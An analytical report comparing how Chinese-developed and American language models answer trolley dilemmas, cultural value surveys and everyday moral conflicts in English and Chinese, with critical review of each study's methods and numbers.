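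On the other dilemmas, DeepSeek's R1 and V3 often disagreed. A count of the published choices shows that they gave different answers to seven of the 27. R1 was closer to two reasoning models from other companies, one of them American, than to V3. It differed from Qwen 3 with reasoning on two dilemmas and from OpenAI's o3-mini on two. Some of these differences could be chance, because the count uses only one answer per model for each dilemma.

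With reasoning turned on, Qwen pulled the lever in 66 percent of dilemmas, up from 59 percent, but its answers came no closer to the players'. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. On average, the models pulled the lever in 66 percent of dilemmas by default, 82 percent when the prompt told them to follow utilitarianism, and 31 percent when it stressed loyalty to family. Since one phrase can change the results this much, small differences between developers are weak evidence about their models' morals.

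The comparison with the public deserves caution because the votes aren't broken down by country, and people may play a game with sentient lobsters and million-dollar bribes mainly for fun. Public support for self-sacrifice is also 82 percent in the paper's text but 38 percent in its table. The models' unanimous choices in the simple cases are more trustworthy than the paper's broader claim that DeepSeek's moral tuning is less mature than that of other companies.

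### Whom should a robot help first?

The robot audit by Ng and Kasneci is the only one of these studies that tests a Chinese-developed model against differences between China and other countries. They turned three Moral Machine preferences into lower-stakes choices in which a robot can help only one side. A care robot, for example, has time for either three residents with dementia or one. Another must choose between an autistic child and a grandparent with dementia, and a third between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need physical therapy.

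The audit has nine such scenarios, each with four versions of the prompt. Ng and Kasneci ran them in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, 100 times each. They tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and a DeepSeek model they call R1. The DeepSeek results are probably for V3, because the identifier they list, "deepseek-chat", was DeepSeek's name for V3 in April 2025.

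The researchers compared only the order of the countries, not the models' percentages with people's, because helping someone first is not the same as sparing their life. For example, Americans favour the larger group more strongly than Chinese participants do, so a model that reflects this difference should choose the larger group more often in English than in Chinese. Kendall's tau is the average score across all pairs of countries, where a pair counts as 1 if the order is right, −1 if it is reversed and 0 if there is a tie. It was −0.05 for DeepSeek, 0.01 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Gemini and 0.32 for Mistral. DeepSeek, the Chinese-developed model, did not reproduce the differences between countries, and Mistral, which is French, did best.

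In dilemmas about group size, DeepSeek gave the same answer all 100 times in 38 of its 48 combinations of scenario, prompt and language. Across the four models, these fixed answers mostly favoured the larger group. A model that always favours the larger group in every language can't reflect a weaker preference for it in China.

The models' choices about age depended more on the scenario than on the country. When the models answered in Chinese, 14 of 16 results strongly favoured the autistic child over the grandparent. But when a young adult recovering from an accident and an older adult with a degenerative condition both needed help to keep their welfare support, 13 of 16 favoured the older adult. These figures cover all four models, so they aren't specific to DeepSeek. Testing only one scenario about age could make the same models appear to strongly favour either the young or the old.

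DeepSeek treated status differently in Chinese and English. In English, it chose to help the higher-status person only 3 percent of the time on average. In Chinese, it chose that person at least half the time in 8 of 12 combinations. This did not make DeepSeek more like the Chinese human participants, whose preference for higher-status people was slightly weaker than the Americans'.

DeepSeek's tau rose by 0.41 when the prompt described which side people in the country tend to favour and gave a counterexample. That prompt contained much of the answer, so the improvement shows that the model can follow a description of local preferences, not that its choices match them by default.

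The audit has two weaknesses that could affect these comparisons. Each type of dilemma has only one scenario in each setting, and option A is always the larger, younger or higher-status side. Ng and Kasneci checked for a bias towards option A by subtracting the same amount from every result, and found that little changed. But that check would not detect a bias that is stronger in one language than in another, which could distort the order of the countries.

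### Do the models share the weaker Chinese preferences?

The evidence so far points to a strong preference for saving more lives: DeepSeek gave rigid answers in the robot audit, and both DeepSeek and Qwen models were willing to pull the lever. The models show no clear preference on age. The description that may apply to Qwen 2 72B suggests a strong preference for saving the young, while the robot audit suggests that the choice depends on the scenario.

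Even a clear result would be hard to attribute to China, because the difference between Chinese and American participants is small compared with the differences between models. On the AMCE scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the country scores imply that difference is at most about 0.3, both for sparing more people and for sparing the young. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's data, models' preference for sparing more people ranges from −0.4 for two small Gemma 2 models to nearly 1.0 for OpenAI's o1-mini, and all three models come from American companies.

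American models can also have a weak preference for the young. Most GPT-4o models had an AMCE of about 0.2 for age, compared with 0.5 for people worldwide, and later versions of GPT-3.5 were close to zero. A similarly weak preference in a DeepSeek or Qwen model would not by itself be evidence of Chinese values. Convincing evidence would need several Chinese-developed models to differ in the same direction from American models of similar size on the same scenarios.

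### What the forced choice leaves out

These tests require a model to pick a side. Many people would want a model to refuse to rank lives by sex, fitness or status, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto note that Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of such traits. A model that follows that principle would tend to choose each side about half the time or decline to answer, and either would move it away from the human answers. Closeness to human answers therefore describes a model's choices but doesn't show that they are ethical.

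A choice between two outcomes also doesn't show why the model made it. A model could save five people because it counts lives, because it associates trolley problems with that answer, or because the prompt's wording favors it. Tests that examine reasons can produce different results. On the Defining Issues Test, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower in Chinese than in English, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). Trolley dilemmas also differ from everyday moral conflicts, few of which involve certain death for one of two groups.

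The human benchmark also has problems. The Moral Machine's volunteers in 2016 and 2017 were probably younger and more interested in technology than the general population. The experiment assigned people to countries by their internet address, so it could count a Chinese visitor using a foreign connection as someone from another country. China's low scores come from the volunteers assigned to China, and a representative sample might score closer to the Americans or further from them.

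Even with this benchmark, there is little to compare for GLM, Baichuan and Yi, three of the five main Chinese model families. MultiTP, the lever study and the robot audit don't include them, and Takemoto doesn't report separate results for any of the three. Haslett and colleagues gave value questionnaires to GLM-4-Plus, Baichuan2-13B-Chat and Yi-34B-Chat, but the models' answers about how justifiable divorce is can't show whom they would save.

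## How much do survey answers change between English and Chinese prompts?

Switching the prompt from English to Chinese usually moves a model's survey answers towards those of Chinese respondents, but seldom far enough to match them. The size of the shift varies widely between models. On Hofstede's dimensions, GPT-4.1's scores are close to China's when the prompt is in Chinese, while those of DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 stay closer to the United States' in every condition. Naming a nationality in the prompt changes answers by a similar amount or more.

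### How much of the gap does language close?

Haslett and colleagues estimated how much more similar a model's answers are to a respondent's when the prompt language, the persona or the developer's country matches the respondent's nationality.

| What matches the respondent's nationality | MFQ-2 | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Developer's country | 0.004 | 0.008 |

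Switching from English to Chinese prompts closes 28 percent of the gap between a model's similarity to Americans and its similarity to Chinese respondents on the WVS, and 19 percent on the MFQ-2. On the WVS, the switch raises similarity to Chinese respondents by 0.042 and lowers similarity to Americans by the same amount, so the gap of about 0.30 shrinks by 0.084. On the MFQ-2, the gap of about 0.175 shrinks by 0.034. Switching from an American to a Chinese persona closes 25 percent of the gap on the WVS and 16 percent on the MFQ-2.

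Switching both the prompt language and the persona to Chinese still leaves the models closer to Americans. The published WVS gap pairs each nationality with its own language, so it lies midway between the gaps for all-English and all-Chinese prompting. If the answers without a persona also lie midway between those with an American and a Chinese persona, the gap falls from about 0.38 for English prompts with an American persona to about 0.22 for Chinese prompts with a Chinese persona.

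These shares are approximate on the WVS because refusals left different groups of models for each calculation. The gap was calculated from 15 models and the language and persona effects from 17, with only 14 models in both groups.

The prompt's language matters about four or five times as much as the developer's country. On average, an American model prompted in Chinese therefore answers slightly more like Chinese respondents than a Chinese-developed model prompted in English does.

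### Six models on Hofstede's questions

Haslett's estimates are averages over many models. In *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) give separate results for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and four OpenAI models. They asked each model Hofstede's 24 questions in English and in simplified Chinese, with an American persona, a Chinese persona or neither. Each of the 36 combinations of model, language and persona had to complete the questionnaire 20 times, the minimum sample size in Hofstede's manual, for a total of 17,280 answers.

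Luther and Brown calculated the six dimension scores from the average answers and added up their absolute differences from each country's published scores. They call a total of up to 90 strong alignment and a total of up to 120 soft alignment. The published scores of China and the United States differ by a total of 236 points. The table gives each model's distance from China, with its distance from the United States in brackets.

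| Model | English | Chinese | English, Chinese persona | Chinese, Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 299 (69) | 234 (120) | 177 (139) | 243 (63) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245 (76) | 196 (145) | 171 (155) | 222 (102) |
| GPT-4 | 128 (192) | 228 (185) | 161 (165) | 230 (168) |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 (155) | 89 (183) | 161 (179) | 93 (176) |
| GPT-4o | 216 (87) | 186 (137) | 115 (130) | 122 (137) |
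| GPT-5 | 223 (77) | 213 (99) | 164 (268) | 149 (182) |

Both DeepSeek models are closer to the United States than to China in all four of these conditions and in the two with an American persona. When prompted in English without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 is further from China than the United States is.

Switching from English to Chinese prompts affects GPT-4.1 the most. Its Chinese answers show the only strong alignment with China in the study, and five of its six dimension scores move towards China's. More than a third of the gain in alignment comes from power distance, where its score rises from 11 to 93, compared with China's 80. GPT-4 moves in the opposite direction. Its English answers are closer to China than to the United States, but its Chinese answers are 100 points further from China.

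Across the six models, Chinese prompts reduce the total distance from China by 15.2 percent. The reduction would be 5 percent without GPT-4.1 and 25 percent without GPT-4.

Adding a Chinese persona to an English prompt reduces the distance between the models' answers and China's by 29.8 percent, about twice as much as translating the prompt into Chinese does. The persona brings every model except GPT-4 closer to China than its default English answers were. With the persona, all four OpenAI models are closer to China than to the United States, but neither DeepSeek model is.

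Adding the Chinese persona to a Chinese prompt reduces the distance from China by only another 7.5 percent, and it moves both DeepSeek models farther away. When asked in Chinese to answer as an average Chinese person, DeepSeek-V3 comes within 63 points of the United States, the smallest distance from that country in any of the 36 conditions. Its individualism score is then 97, compared with 10 for the same persona in English and a published score of 20 for China.

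Jumps this large can come from small changes in the answers. Hofstede's formulas multiply differences between average answers by 25, 35 or 40, so changing one answer by a single step on the five-point scale can move a dimension by up to 40 points. DeepSeek-V3's two individualism scores are 87.5 points apart, which is a total change of 2.5 steps across four questions.

To make sure the models answered, Luther and Brown changed questions about the respondent to questions about "the average person", and even the prompts without a nationality told the model that it was an average person. In a Chinese prompt, that could reasonably mean the average person in China. GPT-4.1's answers may therefore have shifted because they described people in China, drawing on a good deal of information about Chinese society. This makes the shift weak evidence that the model holds different values in Chinese.

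### Predicting how a population answers

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, selected 144 opinion questions from wave 7 and asked each model what percentage of a population would choose each option. For the Chinese version, they used the survey's own translation of the questions.

The alignment score depends on how much of the model's predicted distribution has to move, and how far, to match the human one. Suppose a question has four options, and the model puts 10 percentage points too many on option 1 and 10 too few on option 3. Those 10 points have to move two steps, so the distance is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. Dividing by the three steps between the first and last options gives 0.067, so the score for that question is 1 − 0.067 = 0.933. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

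The table shows alignment with Chinese respondents for six of the eight models.

| Model | English | Chinese | English, Chinese persona | Chinese, Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.832 | 0.863 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.795 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.872 |
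| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |

Every model describes Chinese opinion better when prompted in Chinese than in English, including the two not shown, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Aya 23. The average gain is 0.024, almost the same as the gain from adding a Chinese persona to the English prompt. Combining the Chinese prompt with the persona works better than either alone. GPT-5 benefits little from the combination because the persona alone already raises its score to 0.895.

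Prompting DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese reduces its American lean but doesn't remove it. In English, R1 scores 0.897 for the United States and 0.817 for China. A Chinese prompt raises the China score to 0.850, closing about 40 percent of the gap. R1's answers in Chinese are therefore still further from those of Chinese respondents than its answers in English are from those of Americans.

GPT-4 gains 0.037 here when prompted in Chinese, but in Luther and Brown's study Chinese prompts move it sharply away from China. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the questions, answer format and human benchmark all differ. But they do mean that a model's response to Chinese prompts on one questionnaire can't predict its response on another.

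### Language and nationality are different cues

A prompt in Chinese also gives the model a hint about who might be asking. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared translating the prompt with three ways of naming a country in it: stating that the user came from there, asking the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking it how someone from there would answer. The study used 101 WVS questions and 13 combinations of language and country, including Chinese and China.

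The score measures how far each prompt moved the model from its default English answer towards the answers of the matching human group. A positive score means the model moved closer to the group, and a negative score means it moved away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
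| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |

Translation alone changed Qwen's answers about as much as the American models', but it moved Qwen's answers further from those of the language's speakers. Qwen's answers came closer only when the prompt asked it to play a person from the country or predict how one would answer. These results are averages over all 13 combinations, so they don't show how Chinese prompts affected Qwen. China was among the countries for which naming the country in the prompt helped the models most.

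Even the prediction prompt, which improved Qwen most on religion and science and on gender and inclusion, made it slightly worse on democracy and on trust in institutions. The result on trust matters because people in China trust institutions far more than the world average. GPT-5.4 also missed this high level of trust when asked to predict Chinese answers.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the effect of prompt language from that of the user's country more cleanly, but tested only American models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Advice in Chinese averaged 3.95 when the user mentioned no country. When the user added "I am from China", the average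 was 3.50 whether the prompt was in Chinese or English.

Across all the countries in the audit, with the country stated, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. The audit's comparison of this advice with public opinion is unreliable because it matches dilemmas to the wrong survey questions. For example, it treats question 45, which is about respect for authority, as a question about divorce.

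Writing a prompt in Chinese and describing a person as Chinese can shift a model's answers in opposite directions, so one can't simply substitute for the other. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o rated how depressed a friend was. Its ratings were higher when the friend's message was in English than when it was in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7), but also higher when the friend was Chinese and lived in China than when the friend was an English speaker in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). DeepSeek-V3 also gave higher ratings in English.

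### Are models more "interdependent" in Chinese?

The best-known claim about prompt language comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour), which tested two ideas from cultural psychology. People with an interdependent orientation put relationships and harmony first, while people with an independent orientation stress personal goals. Holistic thinkers explain events by their context, while analytic thinkers look to the traits of the person or object involved. Earlier research had found Chinese people more interdependent and holistic than Americans.

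Lu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's Ernie psychological tests of interdependence and holistic thinking, and collected 100 answers per test in each language. Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), the difference carried over to practical advice. In Chinese, the models were more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about the customer's family over one about the customer alone. Telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person produced a similar shift.

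In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that Lu and colleagues used only two models and between 4 and 12 items per test. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four similar experiments and gave them to eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B, Kimi K2, Ernie 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They found no overall effect of language in any experiment. The journal declined to publish their comment, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions.

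This replication weakens the general claim but does not refute it. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang could not repeat the same test. In one experiment, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If a Chinese persona in English has the effect Lu and colleagues reported, this instruction would hide the difference between languages that the experiment was meant to detect. Sun and Wang also found significant language effects for individual models in seven of 32 comparisons, where chance would produce one or two. Language evidently affects some models on some tasks, but this is a narrower result than a cultural tendency shared by all of them.

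Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*. They compared GPT-4o with Ernie 4.5 in both languages, along with an image generator from each company, on eight tasks with 100 runs per condition. One task, explaining why an employee kept arriving late, supports Lu and colleagues' findings. The models gave more weight to collective causes in Chinese than in English (3.05 vs. 2.93) and slightly less to individual ones (4.68 vs. 4.74). The shift in individual causes came from Ernie, while GPT-4o's weighting of them did not change significantly.

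On another task, the two models shifted in opposite directions, so their average score barely changed. They had to choose the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. East Asians more often make the relational choice, pairing the seagull with the sky, while Americans more often pair it with the dog because both are animals. The models' average score for relational choices was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. The Chinese model, Ernie, scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78). The averages imply that the American model GPT-4o's score rose from about 7.3 in English to 8.9 in Chinese. Only GPT-4o shifted in the direction Lu and colleagues would predict.

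On questions about feelings, the models gave stronger answers in English. Americans tend to value excitement more than Chinese people do, and calm less, but the models rated both higher in English. Asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm, Ernie gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant, and use the term "machine culture" for patterns like these that match no human group. Two models are too few to establish a common culture, but the data show that changing the language can alter answers without making them more Chinese.

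### Do Chinese-developed models shift more?

Haslett's regression can't test whether models trained on more Chinese text change more when the prompt is in Chinese. Its form forces the average reduction in the gap between similarity to Americans and similarity to Chinese respondents to be the same for Chinese-developed and American models. It can only show how much of that reduction comes from greater similarity to Chinese respondents and how much from lower similarity to Americans. On the WVS, a Chinese prompt raises Chinese-developed models' similarity to Chinese respondents by about 0.048 and lowers their similarity to Americans by about 0.037. For American models, the increase is about 0.037 and the decrease about 0.048.

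The other studies point weakly towards a larger shift in Chinese-developed models:

- In Luther and Brown's data, Chinese prompts reduce the distance from China by 21 percent for the two DeepSeek models and 11 percent for the four OpenAI models. Without GPT-4, the OpenAI figure rises to 28 percent and the order reverses.
- In the study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, the average gain is 0.034 for the three Chinese-developed models and 0.022 for the four American ones. Without DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese-developed models' gain falls to 0.025.
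- In Sun and Wang's experiments, five of the seven significant effects involve Chinese-developed models, and GPT-4.1 accounts for the other two.

In the study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, switching from English to Chinese prompts moves DeepSeek-V3's answers closer to those of Chinese respondents, and the shift is larger than for any other model. But its English answers are further from Chinese respondents than those of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its Chinese answers still match them less closely than those of GPT-4 and GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3 also improves the most when the researchers ask in German and compare its answers with those of Germans. It seems to be unusually sensitive to language in general, so its shift in Chinese is weak evidence that English prompts conceal a Chinese outlook.

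The direction of the shift also depends on what the prompt asks for. Models' answers move most clearly towards those of Chinese respondents when the prompt gives the model a nationality, asks about an average person or requests percentages for a population. Wedgwood and colleagues' translated prompts instead asked for the option that best matched the model's own view. The answers of three of the four models, including Qwen3-235B, moved slightly away from those of people who speak the prompt's language.

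## Does a moral verdict change when the dilemma is put in Chinese?

Across nine models, about one verdict in five changes when an everyday conflict is presented entirely in Chinese rather than entirely in English, and most models become more lenient in Chinese towards the person telling the story. Chinese-developed models shift more than Western ones on average, largely because of Baidu's Ernie. There is little sign that verdicts given in Chinese are closer to those of Chinese people. The models become stricter in Chinese on dilemmas about bribes, protests and tax evasion.

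### Separating the story from the reasoning

A model asked a question in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese, so an ordinary comparison between languages changes both the input language and the reasoning language. The survey studies and MultiTP, the multilingual trolley test, have this limitation. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*.

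In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the ultimatum when it worked entirely in English but sided with the parents when it worked entirely in Chinese. To find out why, the researchers added two mixed conditions, an English story with Chinese reasoning and a Chinese story with English reasoning. In both, the verdict matched the language of the reasoning, so the model sided with the parents when it reasoned in Chinese about the English story.

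The researchers repeated this with two sets of stories. The first has 847 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they acted wrongly. The second has 1,048 stories adapted from CMoralEval, a 2024 benchmark for Chinese language models with scenarios and answers written by Chinese annotators. Because CMoralEval is multiple-choice, Li and colleagues rewrote its scenarios as first-person posts in the Reddit style. In both sets, the model has to decide whether the narrator acted wrongly.

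Nine models completed all four conditions. Four are Chinese-developed: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.6 and Ernie-4.5-21B, which is much smaller than the Ernie in Haslett's comparison. The other five are Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, GPT-OSS-20B, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B and Mistral's Magistral Medium. Four more models, including Kimi K2, have results only for the all-English and all-Chinese conditions.

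### Which language moves the verdict?

As an example of the calculation, the table gives the percentage of Reddit stories in which Qwen3-235B judged the narrator to be in the wrong.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 37.1 | 34.6 |
| Story in Chinese | 38.8 | 24.1 |

Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the figure by 2.5 points for English stories and 14.7 points for Chinese ones, an average change of 8.6. Switching the story to Chinese raises the figure by 1.7 points when the reasoning is in English and lowers it by 10.5 when the reasoning is in Chinese, an average change of 6.1 if direction is ignored.

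Li and colleagues report that, across the nine models, changing the language a model reasons in shifts the share of "wrong" verdicts on the Reddit stories by 7.2 points, while changing the language of the story shifts it by 3.5. On the Chinese stories the shifts are 6.9 and 3.3 points, so the reasoning language has about twice the effect of the story language in both sets.

The exact factor of two is doubtful. Averaging the rates published for each model gives an effect of 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for the dilemma's language on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Some of the published rates must also be wrong. Grok's reported share of "wrong" verdicts moves by 19 points when only the reasoning language changes, but only 12 percent of its individual verdicts change in that comparison, which is impossible. The direction of the result is more reliable than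 its size, because reasoning language has the larger effect under either calculation.

The story's language also matters more than these averages suggest. Switching it changes 18 percent of individual verdicts on the Reddit stories, the same share as switching the reasoning language. On the Chinese stories, it changes 16 percent, compared with 13 percent for the reasoning language. But changes from switching the story's language go both ways and largely cancel out, whereas reasoning in Chinese shifts verdicts mostly in one direction. On the Reddit stories, 68 percent of the verdicts that changed with the switch to Chinese reasoning went from "wrong" to "not wrong".

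### Do Chinese-developed models change more?

The next table compares the all-English and all-Chinese conditions for six models. The flip rate is the percentage of stories on which a model's English and Chinese verdicts differ, taken from whichever set of stories gave the higher figure. The last two columns show the percentage of narrators the model judged to be in the wrong, first in English and then in Chinese.

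| Model | Maximum flip rate | Reddit stories | Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie-4.5-21B | 36.5 | 54.9 → 30.9 | 45.1 → 31.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.4 | 37.1 → 24.1 | 28.6 → 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0 | 42.7 → 44.8 | 34.5 → 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 17.4 | 43.4 → 31.3 | 31.4 → 26.8 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 34.4 → 28.8 | 31.1 → 28.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 16.2 | 35.3 → 40.9 | 40.4 → 31.4 |

The four Chinese-developed models span the full range of flip rates, with Ernie the highest of the nine models and GLM the lowest. Their average is 23 percent, compared with 20 percent for the five Western models, but it falls to 19 percent without Ernie.

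The shift towards leniency gives more reason to suspect a difference between Chinese-developed and Western models. From all-English to all-Chinese, the share of "wrong" verdicts on the Reddit stories falls by 10.9 percentage points for the Chinese-developed models and 4.3 for the Western ones. On the Chinese stories, it falls by 7.6 points for the Chinese-developed models and hardly changes for the Western ones. For Kimi K2, a Chinese-developed model, the share on the Reddit stories drops from 29.9 to 14.8 percent.

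Much of this comes from two or three models, however. Without Ernie, the Chinese-developed models' average drop on the Reddit stories is 6.5 points, close to the Western figure. On the Chinese stories, the Western average is near zero only because Nemotron became 13.7 points harsher while the other four became more lenient. GLM became harsher on the Reddit stories and more lenient on the Chinese ones.

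Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with the models' random variation switched off. They did not measure how many verdicts change when a story is reworded in the same language, so some of the flips may have little to do with Chinese.

### Reasoning in the wrong language

The mixed conditions work only if a model reasons in the language the prompt asks for. Models nearly always reasoned in Chinese about English stories when asked to, but they were less reliable when asked to reason in English about Chinese-language stories. In that condition, DeepSeek complied 74 percent of the time, while Ernie complied 37 percent of the time on the Reddit stories and never on the stories of Chinese origin. Not all Chinese-developed models had this problem. GLM complied 98 percent of the time and Qwen 97 percent, compared with 73 percent for the American model Grok.

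Among the six models that complied more than 90 percent of the time, reasoning language changed the share of "wrong" verdicts by 5.2 points and story language changed it by 3.5. The effect of reasoning language was therefore about 1.5 times that of story language, compared with about 2 times across all nine models. The ratio was 3.4 for the other three models, so they account for a good part of the overall difference.

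Ernie never reasoned in English on the Chinese stories, yet it judged 43.6 percent of narrators to be in the wrong when instructed to reason in English and 31.5 percent when instructed to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the reasoning language can't explain the 12-point difference. The instruction may explain it, because it includes the line "You are a native English speaker" or the Chinese equivalent, which is close to a persona prompt. The language of the explanation given with the verdict could also contribute.

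Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation on 30 stories by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50 to 37 percent for Ernie, from 29 to 25 percent for Qwen and from 12 to 8 percent for Claude. The persona may therefore explain part of the effect, but the test was very small, and the drops for Qwen and Claude amount to about one story each.

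DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese under instructions to adapt them culturally where appropriate, so some stories changed setting as well as language. In one post, YouTube clips about a barbecue smoker became videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, and a text message became a WeChat link. When the researchers used Google Translate instead, the language of reasoning still mattered more than the language of the story (7.8 points against 3.4), but the average drop in "wrong" verdicts from all-English to all-Chinese shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The difference between the two translations could be due to chance, though it leaves the size of the shift toward leniency uncertain.

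### More lenient, with much the same priorities

A model could judge more leniently because it weighs moral concerns differently or because it sets a higher bar for calling anyone wrong. To distinguish these, Li and colleagues had five language models score each story on the six MFQ-2 foundations, from −2 if the narrator acts against a concern to 2 if it is the narrator's main principle. They then fitted this equation to each model's verdicts:

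log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ · care + β₂ · equality + ...

P is the probability of a "wrong" verdict. Each weight β shows how a concern changes the verdict, and β₀ is the model's baseline severity. The researchers also split authority into family and institutional authority, because the Reddit stories are mostly about relatives and the Chinese ones about workplaces and public rules.

The order of the weights hardly changed between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The baseline did change. On the Reddit stories, Ernie's β₀ fell from 0.218 in English to −0.939 in Chinese, which lowers the probability of a "wrong" verdict from 55 to 28 percent when every foundation score is zero.

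The models' explanations can still sound very different. In one Chinese story, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The English verdict was that this was censorship, while the Chinese verdict was favorable on the grounds that online management in China stresses "maintaining a clean cyberspace". In a Reddit story, a woman houses her sister's family, who lost their home to medical debts, and tells the sister and her husband to stop showering together. The English verdict went against her. The Chinese explanation was that homeowners may set rules and that shared bathing is awkward in Chinese families, although the family in the original post is not Chinese.

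These cases are not typical, because Li and colleagues chose them for their flipped verdicts and sharp shifts in moral concerns. They cite the cases as evidence that reasoning in Chinese introduces a different moral framework, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that priorities stay stable. The rank correlation deserves more weight because it covers all the stories.

Shorter reasoning may also contribute to the leniency. The models' Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content, but more lenient verdicts also tended to come with shorter explanations. A model that reasons less in Chinese might find less to fault in the narrator.

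### DeepSeek-R1's reasons in two languages

The Defining Issues Test measures moral reasoning more directly. It builds on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops from self-interest through social convention to universal principles. The respondent reads a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and rates the importance of 12 considerations. Scores run from 0 to 100. Low scores indicate concern with self-preservation and personal benefit, middle scores with social convention, and high scores with universal rights and principles.

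In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. GPT-4 had scored 55.7 and 49.4 in earlier research. Both models scored about 6 points lower in Chinese, so R1's drop is not evidence of a trait specific to Chinese-developed models. The gap between the two models is much larger, at about 20 points in either language.

A lower score may also reflect different priorities rather than weaker reasoning. The test ranks universal principles above social convention, so a respondent who gives more weight to duty and social norms loses points even if the reasoning is careful. R1's answers suggest that this happened to some extent. In Chinese it favoured social norms over individual needs and professional duty over personal trust, and in English it tended to do the reverse. These observations rest on the researchers' reading of the responses, and the researchers also describe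 R1 as putting professional duty above kindness in both languages, so the contrast is only partial.

R1's Chinese answers sometimes brought up China when the question did not. In one dilemma about two invented countries, Auroria has clean energy thanks to a rare mineral, while its old rival Gondoria still burns fossil fuels. When asked in Chinese whether Auroria should share its technology, R1 first said that China has always upheld "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy, and is willing to help other developing countries. It then answered yes. This looks more like official language than ordinary Chinese moral opinion. R1 also drew on Indian traditions when answering cultural questions in Hindi, so part of the pattern is a general response to the language of the prompt.

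The researchers also found that on questions from LLM-GLOBE, R1's English reasoning was generally 500 to 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while many of its Chinese answers came with no reasoning at all. Results described as R1 "reasoning in Chinese" can therefore include answers with no visible reasoning.

### Bribes, protests and white lies

The leniency in the Reddit-style stories does not appear in every kind of dilemma. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, from May 2026, has models rate how acceptable an action is from 1 to 5. Its institutional dilemmas include paying off a police officer who invents a traffic offence, joining a banned demonstration, reporting an employer's fraud and hiding income from corrupt tax collectors. Its interpersonal dilemmas include feigning illness to skip a friend's party and secretly taking a larger share of an inheritance.

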